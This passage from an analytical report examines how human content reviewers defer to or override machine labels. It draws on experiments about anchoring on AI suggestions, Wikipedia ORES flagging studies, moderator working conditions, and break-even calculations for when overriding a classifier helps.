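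Uncertain posts are like the tables that required knowledge of the rules. Anybody can see the slur in the woman's post, but to reject the machine's label, a reviewer has to know that the platform lets people quote an insult to complain about it.

### Suggestions on subjective questions

The emissions experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a group. Its task was subjective, as many moderation decisions are. In the published version, 350 people made 7,000 annotations, marking the themes in excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York conversations were about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism".

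Some people saw no suggestions, while others saw themes that a language model had picked. These themes appeared as a plain list, as a list credited to AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. Each person worked on only one version of the task, and five people read every excerpt in each version. The table gives the preprint's figures for how many of GPT-4's themes the readers also chose for the New York excerpts.

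| Readers who chose the model's theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

People were most often unanimous when the form already had the model's answers highlighted. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

People who saw the model's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79 seconds an excerpt, compared with 54 for people working alone, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They felt more confident and did about as well on questions that tested whether they understood the task. They seem to have read the excerpts and then agreed with the model anyway, which looks more like anchoring than rubber-stamping.

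More agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse work. The model's suggestions may have included themes that readers had overlooked, and many excerpts had no single right answer. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current models, whose suggestions would probably be worth accepting more often.

Showing reviewers the machine's label can also inflate its measured accuracy, which is harder to excuse. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority choices of people who had worked alone, and its F1 score, the accuracy measure from the routing experiments, was 0.47. When they scored the same output against the choices of people who had seen the model's suggestions, it was 0.79. A platform that measures its classifier by how often reviewers agree with it risks the same inflation. Its accuracy figure means little unless the platform also discloses whether reviewers could see the machine's label.

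Suggestions can also change how common a problem appears. In 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, a majority of readers working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data". Among readers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, a majority found it in 19.

### Deferring to a machine or to any earlier answer

People might accept a machine's answer because they trust machines, or because they are reluctant to overrule anyone who has already answered. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to distinguish these explanations. Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and an earlier grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the grade at random to either a colleague or an AI.

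The grade was always a 5, and it was always wrong. Some teachers graded a student who had four right answers and deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others graded a student who had one right answer and deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the table shows how far it was, on average, from the deserved one.

| Source of the earlier grade | Too harsh by 3 points | Too lenient by 3 points |
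|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 1.4 points off | 1.9 points off |
| An AI | 1.6 points off | 1.8 points off |

When the teachers were told that the harsh grade came from an AI rather than a colleague, the remaining error was 0.3 points (22%) larger, after adjusting for their backgrounds. For the lenient grade, the stated source made no statistically significant difference.

Most of the error that remained when teachers saw the AI's grade also remained when they saw the colleague's. An earlier answer may therefore influence people a good deal whoever gave it, and the AI label adds a smaller effect in one direction. No group graded without seeing an earlier grade, so some of the 1.4 points may reflect teachers who disagreed with the researchers about what was fair.

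In content moderation, the harsh label is "remove". If reviewers behave like these teachers, they will let more wrongful removals stand when a machine proposes them than when a colleague does. This is a guess, because grading homework differs from judging posts in many ways. The experiment also mainly tested whether teachers would overrule a grade when they had the right answers in front of them, while reviewers must often work out the right answer first.

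The AI label made the largest difference among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of these comparisons are too imprecise to rely on. Younger participants were also more susceptible in the emissions experiment, where those under 35 accepted more wrong suggestions than older ones. Neither experiment supports choosing reviewers because they are comfortable with AI tools.

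The reason the label had this effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying the grades they had just given.

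### Passing on a biased recommendation

Reviewers who treat every group alike can still pass on a classifier's uneven errors. If they check some of the labels, they remove fewer harmless posts, but some groups still lose more than others. For example, if reviewers accept 70% of wrong labels for every group, a group whose harmless posts get twice as many wrong labels as another group's still loses twice as many posts.

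A University of Washington hiring experiment, presented in October 2025, tested whether people pass on a machine's bias when they show little of their own. The researchers asked 528 people online to choose three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

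Without recommendations from the simulated AI, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured it too. When the AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants' choices matched its recommendations about 90% of the time.

Participants may still have considered the evidence. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. Each choice was easy to defend by itself, and the bias became visible only across many choices. Reviewers of borderline posts are in a similar position, since they see the posts one at a time and could justify either decision on many of them.

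In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were members of the public who had done timed sums and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and received more money if a chosen applicant had done many sums or repaid a lot.

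About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. In interviews and workshops afterward, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

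People can be equally likely to follow both systems and still seldom follow either. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, wrote of the same experiment that the human overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasised instead that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both descriptions can be accurate. If people give a machine's advice a little weight and don't adjust that weight when the advice is biased, some of the bias will get through even if nobody accepts the advice without checking it.

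The professionals had more reason than the Washington participants to rely on their own judgment. Their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview results, and the professionals earned money for good choices. They had also just stated their own preferences. Borderline posts are more like the evenly matched candidates in the Washington study, so strong deference seems more likely in a review queue than the European result suggests, though neither experiment tested this.

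Deference can also lead to fair decisions. Participants in the Washington study made even-handed choices when the recommendations were even-handed, and Kyra Wilson, its lead author, saw this as a reason for optimism about well-tuned models. If a classifier makes few mistakes about any group, reviewers who agree with it do little harm.

### Reviewing 1,500 items in a shift

None of the experiments so far involved content moderation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with an experiment on users who report illegal posts. Its 450 participants saw a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law. They had to identify the legal provision that each illegal post violated and explain their choice. Some worked alone, some saw a single provision highlighted by an AI assistant with a brief reason, and some saw AI-provided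 arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the assistance was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

A single AI suggestion made people faster when it was right. When it was wrong, people who had seen it were less accurate than those who had seen arguments on both sides. The suggestion also did not improve the written reasons people gave, and sometimes made them worse.

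Direct evidence about professional reviewers is thin. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet* (Gupta, Thomas and Chatterjee, 2025), an article for The Conversation, reports that there is little data on how working conditions affect moderation decisions. Some field evidence about machine flags comes from Wikipedia, but its moderators are volunteers with no employer's quota to meet. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), the research behind the Conversation article, is based on in-depth interviews with 16 content moderators in India and on watching some of them work over shared screens. Such a study can show how shortcuts arise, but it can't measure how often reviewers accept wrong labels or what they would decide without the machine.

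The moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). With no breaks, that is 19 seconds an item. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. A post may be quicker to read than a table, but these moderators were reviewing material from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East under long, changing guidelines. Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews about outsourced moderation in India, also describes quality and quantity targets and decisions that often take a few seconds.

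Reviewers with too little time can check only a smaller share of labels. Each check may also be less effective. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's answer when they had less time. But more time may not help a reviewer who lacks the relevant cultural knowledge. A reviewer in India who has never come across a particular American community's reclaimed slur may not recognise it even after a minute.

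#### Highlighted words

Moderators' software often marks words that may break a rule. Gupta and colleagues found that moderators under time pressure frequently followed these cues mechanically. The researchers watched one moderator remove flagged words without considering the context. She had been told to ensure "that none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile". The tools could also separate a post from the conversation around it, leaving moderators with less context.

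This moderator's supervisor had told her to treat each highlighted word as a violation, so using her own judgment would have meant disobeying. Automation bias is therefore a poor description of what she did, and training her to be more sceptical of the software would change little while that instruction remained in place.

Under such an instruction, the woman's quoted insult would be removed however clear her complaint was. Creators who reclaim slurs would face the same risk. So would people who describe themselves with neutral words for minority groups, if the software also highlights those words.

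#### Accuracy targets

The moderators were also supposed to be at least 95% accurate. A target like this should discourage careless agreement, but may not if most of the machine's labels are right.

In a hypothetical shift of 1,500 items, the machine labels 96% correctly and gets 60 wrong. A reviewer who accepts every label is 96% accurate and meets the target without correcting any errors. A more careful reviewer who corrects half of the wrong labels and mistakenly overrides 1% of the right ones is about 97% accurate and also meets the target. The careful reviewer has saved 30 posts from a wrong decision and made about 14 new mistakes, but has probably fallen behind on the number of items reviewed.

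The target would be harder to meet in a queue made up only of uncertain posts. If the machine is wrong on 40% of them, a reviewer who always agrees with it would score 60%. But the score depends on how the employer determines the right answer. If its quality checkers also see the machine's label and tend to agree with it, a reviewer who correctly overrules the machine can be marked wrong.

People in insecure jobs have good reason to avoid that risk. One freelance moderator's work group received a message saying that anyone unable to meet the targets could leave.

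#### Two steps or four

On one Indian platform, moderators' screens required two steps to remove a post or end a live stream, but four to reduce a post's visibility. A 28-year-old audio moderator told the researchers that she would never recommend reducing visibility because it took too long. She skipped items the system had flagged for reduced visibility, so some, including accounts impersonating other people, stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

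Chatterjee, quoted by the University of Queensland, says that moderators on some platforms were instead more likely to remove problematic content altogether because removal was quicker. The same two extra steps could therefore leave a harmful post fully visible or lead moderators to remove a creator's post that called for a milder penalty.

If each step takes three seconds, the longer route uses 12 of the 19 seconds available, which leaves the reviewer seven to read and judge the post. The shorter route uses six and leaves 13. In the emissions experiment, having to type a single number made people correct less, even though they had no quota to meet.

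## What confidence flags did to moderators on Wikipedia

Volunteers write and moderate Wikipedia, and the site publishes every edit, including the ones that undo earlier edits. This gives researchers the large record of decisions they need to measure how often a machine's label changes one. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used this record to estimate how a machine's warnings affected moderators on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

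They studied the decision to revert an edit, which means undoing it by restoring the page to its earlier state. For the person who made the edit, this is much like having a post removed.

### Three coloured flags

Wikipedia's moderators often work from a page called Recent Changes, a running list of the latest edits. A classifier called ORES scores each edit by how likely it is to damage the encyclopedia, and a tool called RCFilters puts a coloured dot beside edits that score above certain thresholds. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The yellow threshold is low enough to catch most damaging edits, along with many harmless ones, while few harmless edits reach the red threshold. By default the list shows only orange and red, but moderators can turn yellow on.

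At the time of the study, the list also showed the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, of anyone who edited without logging in. For registered editors it showed a username, which was red if they had no user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Most committed editors create a user page early on, so a red name suggests a newcomer.

On Wikipedia, an edit stays up unless a volunteer notices it and chooses to revert it, whereas in a review queue someone has to decide on every post.

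### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

Moderators would revert flagged edits more often than unflagged ones even if they ignored the flags, because the flagged edits are worse on average. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used regression discontinuity to isolate the flags' effect.

Suppose the yellow threshold is 0.30 (an invented number). An edit that scores 0.31 gets a yellow flag and one that scores 0.29 doesn't, although the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. If moderators revert the first kind much more often, the flag is probably the reason. The researchers compared edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Even in that narrow band, higher-scoring edits are slightly worse, so they fitted a trend on each side and measured the jump where the two trends meet the threshold:

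log(p / (1 − p)) = α₁(s − c) + τF + α₂(s − c)F + w

Here p is the chance that somebody reverts the edit within 48 hours, s is the edit's score and c is the threshold. F is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The two α terms describe the trends, and w allows for differences between language editions. τ is the flag's effect. It was 1.23 for the yellow flag, which multiplies the odds of a revert by about 3.4. The table gives the resulting estimates for English Wikipedia.

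| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, "maybe damaging" | 5.6% | 17% |
| Orange, "likely damaging" | 25% | 47% |
| Red, "very likely damaging" | 73% | 80% |

An edit just below the red threshold is well above the orange one, so the last row compares a red flag with an orange flag rather than with no flag. That may be one reason the jump is small. The size of the yellow jump is more surprising, since moderators saw yellow flags only if they had turned them on.

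The method works only if editors can't steer their scores to just below a threshold, and if nothing except the flag changes there. Few vandals are likely to try that. But on some language editions, bots automatically revert edits that score above the red threshold, so part of the jump at that threshold may come from the bots rather than moderators.

A jump in reverts at the threshold also doesn't show whether moderators reverted more edits overall. If the flags drew their attention away from edits just below the threshold, some of the jump would come from fewer reverts there. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare reverts before and after Wikipedia introduced ORES, but the rates varied too much over time for a clear answer.

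Platforms could run the same kind of test on their own records. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) used a version of it to study the effects of deleting comments on another platform. Scores above that platform's threshold made deletion more likely but not certain, so the study divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the deletion rate.

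### Registered and unregistered editors

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person by the average behaviour of a group. It differs from discrimination based on dislike, because the decision-maker may only be trying to predict well. Moderators on Wikipedia have a reason to do it, since unregistered editors do more damage on average, and one guide to the site advises anyone hunting vandalism to "consider the source". As a result, unregistered editors who make good edits attract undue scrutiny. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call people in this position "overprofiled".

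They thought flags might reduce the problem by exposing bad edits from people moderators normally trust. The gap did narrow at the yellow and orange thresholds.

| Flag | Editors | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

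The yellow flag reduced the gap from about 9 percentage points to 5, and the orange flag from 18 to about 6. Near the yellow threshold, moderators reverted an unregistered editor's unflagged edit about as often as a registered editor's flagged one. At the red threshold, the flag had a somewhat larger effect on unregistered editors, though the bots make that result harder to trust.

Moderators reverted more edits by both groups once the edits were flagged, but the gap narrowed because the revert rate rose more for registered editors. Unregistered editors made 87% of the edits near the orange threshold, so a rough calculation suggests that they accounted for about four-fifths of the extra reverts there. Near the yellow threshold, they made 45% of the edits and accounted for about a third of the extra reverts.

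ORES was biased against unregistered editors. In a blog post about *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis writes that it greatly overestimated how likely their edits were to be damaging, and calls it surprising that such a classifier could still make the outcome less biased. At the same score, an unregistered editor's edit is less likely to be damaging than a registered editor's. Even equal revert rates would therefore be unfair to unregistered editors, and the remaining gap of five or six points understates the unfairness.

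*Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) gives some evidence against another possible explanation for the smaller effect on unregistered editors, that ORES is bad at spotting the damage they do, so its flags give moderators less reason to revert their edits. The paper compared ORES's scores with hand judgments of a sample of edits, using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen damaging edit above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ORES reached 0.81 for unregistered editors and only 0.66 for registered ones.

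The Wikipedia results can't show how stereotypes about social groups, such as those based on ethnicity or gender, affect reviewers, because being unregistered is a different kind of status. Most people can change it by creating an account, and a community may reasonably treat accounts as a sign of commitment. Moderators also see this status beside every edit, whereas they often have to guess a creator's ethnicity or gender.

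### Editors with and without a profile page

Among registered editors, the yellow flag widened the gap between those with a user page and those without one.

| Registered editors | Chance of a revert just below the yellow threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| No user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| User page | 4% | 7.4% |

The gap grew from less than two percentage points to almost 11. The study detected no difference at the orange and red thresholds, but it had little chance of finding one because people with user pages made only about 1% of the edits near orange and fewer than 700 of those near red.

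TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that editors without a user page may not have been overprofiled in the first place. This fits the finding that, just below the threshold, moderators reverted edits by editors with and without user pages at similar rates. If so, the flags had little unfair scrutiny to offset, while ORES was somewhat biased against editors without user pages. ORES was more biased against unregistered editors, but they also already faced more suspicion.

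Flags may also strengthen some cues about the editor. A moderator might overlook a red username in a long list, but notice it after a yellow dot draws attention to that line, and take it as confirmation. The study can't test this because it couldn't vary the cues independently of the people they describe.

On either explanation, the effect of a biased classifier depends partly on whom moderators would watch without it. A platform can't assume that flags will help a group of creators just because they helped unregistered editors on Wikipedia. If reviewers had been treating that group's posts much like everyone else's, biased flags could lead them to treat those posts differently.

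The group that lost out here matters to Wikipedia. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that well-meaning newcomers make many of the yellow-flagged edits, and that people are less likely to keep contributing after a revert, especially an unexplained one.

### Reverts that a third person undid

Reverting more edits helps if those edits were damaging and does harm if they weren't. The researchers couldn't judge millions of edits one by one, so they counted "controversial" reverts. A revert was controversial if a third person, neither the original editor nor the moderator who made the revert, later undid it. This measure relies on the community's view of which reverts were wrong.

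For unregistered editors, flags slightly lowered the share of reverts that were controversial, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. At the yellow threshold, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The study found no effect for editors without a user page, and it could not establish whether flags changed the share more for one group than another.

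TeBlunthuis and colleagues take the decline as evidence that flags help moderators make fewer unfair reverts. But the decline is in the share of reverts that were controversial, and the total number of reverts grew. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, moderators would revert about 335, and a third person would undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above the threshold, moderators would revert about 502, and a third person would undo about 14. So an unregistered editor's edit was more likely to be controversially reverted if it was flagged, even though each revert was a little less likely to be controversial. However, about 163 of the 167 extra reverts stood.

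A revert that nobody undoes isn't necessarily right. Somebody has to notice a bad revert and care enough to undo it, which may seldom happen for a stranger's small edit. Whoever reviews the revert may also have seen the flag on the original edit, and if it persuaded them too, controversial reverts would become rarer without moderators becoming more accurate.

### Drawing attention or suggesting a verdict

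A flag makes an edit stand out in the list and also suggests that the edit is damaging. Moderators might therefore revert more flagged edits because they open more of them, or because they judge them more harshly after opening them. In laboratory experiments on reliance, participants had to look at every item, so only harsher judgment could affect the results. On Wikipedia, both could affect how many edits are reverted, and the study design can't separate them because the same dot attracts attention and shows the machine's label.

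TeBlunthuis thinks attention explains the results. Moderators already scrutinize unregistered editors, so flagging their edits adds little, but flags draw attention to damage by registered editors that moderators would otherwise miss. The group results fit this explanation, but they also fit the other one, because a warning about an editor the moderator trusts is more likely to change the moderator's mind than a warning about an editor already under suspicion.

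The difference matters for platforms with review queues. If the flags work mainly by attracting attention, much of the Wikipedia effect would disappear in a queue, where a reviewer opens every post anyway, and the narrower gap might too. If they work mainly by suggesting a verdict, the results are a warning about undercorrection. Public records aren't enough to tell which is true, because they show who reverted an edit but not who read it and left it alone. An experiment could test this by using the score to choose which edits moderators must read, then showing the flag to only half of the moderators.

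### A replication with much smaller jumps

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, used the same method on edits from 2019 and 2020 in the 17 language editions that had all three flags. The red flag raised the chance of a revert by about three percentage points. The yellow flag had an overall effect close to zero, though it had tripled the chance of a revert in the first study.

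Near the yellow threshold, moderators reverted about 13% of the edits in the first study and about 10% in the second. These rates are roughly similar, but the studies differ on whether the rate jumps at the threshold or climbs steadily through it.

The choice of language editions could explain part of the difference. So could the way each study handled the thresholds, which changed during the period. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reconstructed the threshold in force at the time of each edit, while Wang and Zhu's formula has one threshold for each flag on each edition. If Wang and Zhu didn't track the changes, they would have counted some flagged edits as unflagged and some unflagged edits as flagged, which would shrink their estimate of the jump. That would favour TeBlunthuis and colleagues' larger estimates, but neither paper settles the question.

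Wang and Zhu also split the editions by size. In those with fewer than 100,000 edits a month, the yellow flag raised the chance of a revert by about 2.4 percentage points. In those with more than 500,000, the red flag had the largest effect, raising the chance by about 3.6 points. They suggest that moderators on busy editions focus on removing the worst vandalism quickly, while those on quiet editions try to catch everything.

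The effect on the gap between anonymous (unregistered) and registered editors also depended on size. The table shows the factor by which the yellow flag multiplied each group's odds of being reverted, so 1 means no effect.

| Size of edition | Anonymous editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.30 | 2.59 |
| Medium | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Large | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The gap narrowed in small editions, widened in medium ones and didn't detectably change in large ones. Only about 5% of the edits near the yellow threshold in small editions came from anonymous editors, so the clearest sign of greater fairness comes from editions where few anonymous editors were affected. Wang and Zhu suspect that the medium editions differ because ORES was trained on separate data for each language, so the way it scored the two groups may have varied between editions.

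Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that flags change some moderators' decisions. The size of the change is uncertain, and flagging seems to narrow the gap only under some conditions.

### Wikipedia's newer models

Wikipedia has been developing replacements for ORES, an old kind of classifier built from decision trees. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) trained one model for 47 languages and compared how often it flagged unregistered and registered editors. For comparison, moderators had reverted unregistered editors 7.9 times as often as registered ones.

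| Model | Flag rate for unregistered editors, relative to registered | AUC, all editors | AUC, unregistered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 20.0 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| New model, with information about the editor | 9.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New model, without it | 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Trokhymovych and colleagues preferred the version with information about the editor because it was the most accurate overall and its ratio was closest to 7.9. But the 7.9 figure comes from moderators' past decisions. If moderators were too suspicious of unregistered editors, a model that matches those decisions reproduces that bias. Without this information, the model was almost as accurate on unregistered editors' edits and still did as well as ORES overall. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a similar choice for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. A model without information about the editor had the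 best fairness scores, but the researchers chose a more accurate one that was still fairer than ORES.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has also been adding a newer "revert risk" model to Recent Changes. It first planned a single flag at 0.95. In 2025 its engineers calculated a separate threshold for each edition, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, a page on its public task tracker. They set each threshold to flag 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. On German Wikipedia, 18% of the edits above the threshold had been reverted. On Urdu Wikipedia only 1% had, although that may partly reflect how few people check edits there. A moderator who trusts the flag equally on both editions will probably make far more mistakes on the Urdu one.

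The hypothesis for this rollout, listed on Wikimedia Phabricator, is that moderators with the new tools will check more edits. It doesn't mention gaps between groups of editors.

In November 2025, English Wikipedia also changed the cue that marks unregistered editors, replacing their IP address with a temporary account name such as "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). Moderators can still recognise these editors at a glance. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* found no significant change in the number of edits or in the share made by people who weren't logged in. It also compared registrations and blocks, but not reverts.

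## Overriding the machine when it was right

A post either breaks the rule or it doesn't, so when the reviewer and the machine disagree, one of them is right. If removing a harmless post is as bad as leaving up a violation, overrides do more good than harm as long as more than half of them are right.

Whether a reviewer manages that depends on skill, and also on how often the machine was wrong to begin with.

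### The break-even score

Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of the posts that break a rule and 70% of the harmless ones. The machine labels every post in the queue "remove", and its scores are well calibrated. The table shows what the reviewer does with 100 posts at each of two scores.

| | Score 0.6 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 60 | 90 |
| Harmless posts | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless posts the reviewer rescues | 28 | 7 |
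| Violations the reviewer wrongly releases | 12 | 18 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 70% | 28% |
| Correct decisions without review | 60 | 90 |
| Correct decisions with review | 76 | 79 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but at 0.9 only 10 posts are harmless and 90 are violations, so most of the overrides are mistakes.

At a score of p, accepting every label gives the right decision on a share p of the posts. The reviewer gets this share right:

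0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1 × p

The two are equal when p is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. Below that score this reviewer improves on the machine, and above it the platform would do better to accept the labels. For a reviewer who recognises a share a of the violations and a share b of the harmless posts:

break-even score = b / (b + 1 − a)

By the same reasoning, overriding the machine's "fine" labels helps only if the score is above (1 − b) / (1 − b + a), or about 0.27 for this reviewer. With the invented thresholds of 0.3 and 0.95 from the start of this report, the reviewer would therefore help on most of the queue but do harm on posts scored between 0.78 and 0.95.

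The break-even score doesn't justify forbidding overrides above it, because the calculation requires scores that are calibrated for the posts in question, and classifiers give inflated scores to some groups' posts. If only 60% of a group's posts with a score of 0.9 break the rule, the reviewer raises correct decisions on them from 60 to 76 per 100, as in the table's first column. A ban on overrides would therefore harm that group most.

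In the example, the reviewer is also equally skilled at every score. In practice, harmless posts that score 0.9 probably look bad to people too, so the reviewer may recognise fewer than 70% of them as harmless. But a reviewer who can see the score can require stronger evidence before overriding a 0.9 than a 0.6.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Leaving up a credible death threat is worse than removing a harmless joke. For milder rules, the wrongful removal may be the worse mistake. If a wrongful removal is k times as bad as a missed violation, the break-even score becomes:

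k × b / (k × b + 1 − a)

and the share of overrides that must be right falls from one half to 1 / (1 + k). For the same reviewer, this gives:

| Worse mistake | Overrides that must be right | Break-even score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation, 5 times as bad | 83% | 0.41 |
| Missed violation, twice as bad | 67% | 0.64 |
| Neither | 50% | 0.78 |
| Wrongful removal, twice as bad | 33% | 0.88 |
| Wrongful removal, 5 times as bad | 17% | 0.95 |

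If the machine labels posts "remove" only when they score above 0.5, the reviewer in the first row should never override a "remove" label. In the last row, the reviewer can be wrong in five of six overrides and still do as much good as harm.

These harms fall on users, but reviewers also have to think about how a mistake would affect them personally, and a machine's recommendation can change that. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to a change in the personal consequences for judges, who could presumably point to the advice if a released defendant committed a crime. A reviewer who overrides a "remove" label can't point to the machine's advice if the post later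 causes a scandal.

### Distrust after a mistake

People often stop following an algorithm after seeing it fail, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people preferred human judgment even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Seeing the same mistake repeatedly made people rely on the algorithm less, and letting them adjust its output a little made them more willing to use it.

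Review queues could encourage this distrust, because they show reviewers an unrepresentative sample of the machine's work. A reviewer who mostly sees posts scored around 0.6 will find the machine wrong about 40% of the time and will seldom see the easy posts it gets right. That reviewer has good reason to override labels at 0.6, but may carry the habit over to posts scored 0.9, particularly if the screen doesn't show the score.

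Seeing errors doesn't always have this effect. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, three wrong suggestions at the start made no clear difference.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates two motives for rejecting an algorithm's advice. Some people believe the algorithm is less able than a human, and others simply dislike using it. Publishing the classifier's accuracy might win over reviewers who doubt its ability but would probably do little for those who dislike using it.

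### Vivid cases that have nothing to do with the decision

People can also override good advice because something unrelated is on their minds. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. The researchers looked at what judges did after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or kidnapping, while on release for another charge.

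Over their next four shifts, the judges released unrelated defendants less often, by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The judges were mostly overriding advice to release low-risk people, and misconduct among those they released did not detectably fall as a result of the extra caution. Their release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

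None of this research tested content reviewers, but they see disturbing material every day. A reviewer who has just watched footage of a real beating may be quicker to see a threat in the next dark joke and remove it, even though the machine correctly labelled it "fine".

### Ten comments without an agreed right answer

The break-even calculation assumes that each post has a right answer. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, shows how hard that answer can be to determine. He compared how a platform's AI, its professional moderators and 863 of its registered users judged the same ten comments from AOL's comment sections, two in each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

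The AI and the professionals agreed on six comments and disagreed on these four:

| Comment | AI | Professional moderator | Users who would publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing | Publish | Block | 78% |
| Sexually explicit | Publish | Block | 67% |
| Hate speech (first) | Publish | Block | 58% |
| Hate speech (second) | Hold | Publish | 50% |

If the professionals' decisions are the standard, the moderators corrected an AI error in all four cases. But if the standard is what most users wanted, the moderators were wrong to override the AI in the first three, and the fourth was almost a tie.

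Barnoy does not treat the decisions of the AI, the professional moderators or the users as the correct answer. Professionals have to apply the company's rules and consider its legal and commercial risks, while users express what they will tolerate. Across all ten comments, the users' decisions matched the AI's 65% of the time and the professionals' 54% of the time. The AI was therefore closer than the professionals to the users' taste, but this does not show that it was more accurate.

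Ten comments are too few to tell which categories cause the most disagreement. The AI's answer was also only a first step. "Publish" meant posting the comment and sending it to a moderator, so a moderator who blocked it wasn't necessarily rejecting a firm decision. OpenWeb, which runs the comment system, conducted the survey itself.

The users' reasons also show that someone can recognise a violation and still override the label. In 38% of decisions to publish, the user thought the comment wasn't toxic. In another 35%, the user accepted that it was toxic but didn't think it was bad enough to remove, and in 8% the user appealed to free speech. Reviewers who hold either of the last two views disagree with the rule or with how strictly the platform applies it, so training them to recognise hate speech better would not change their decisions.

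### Knowledge that only one side has

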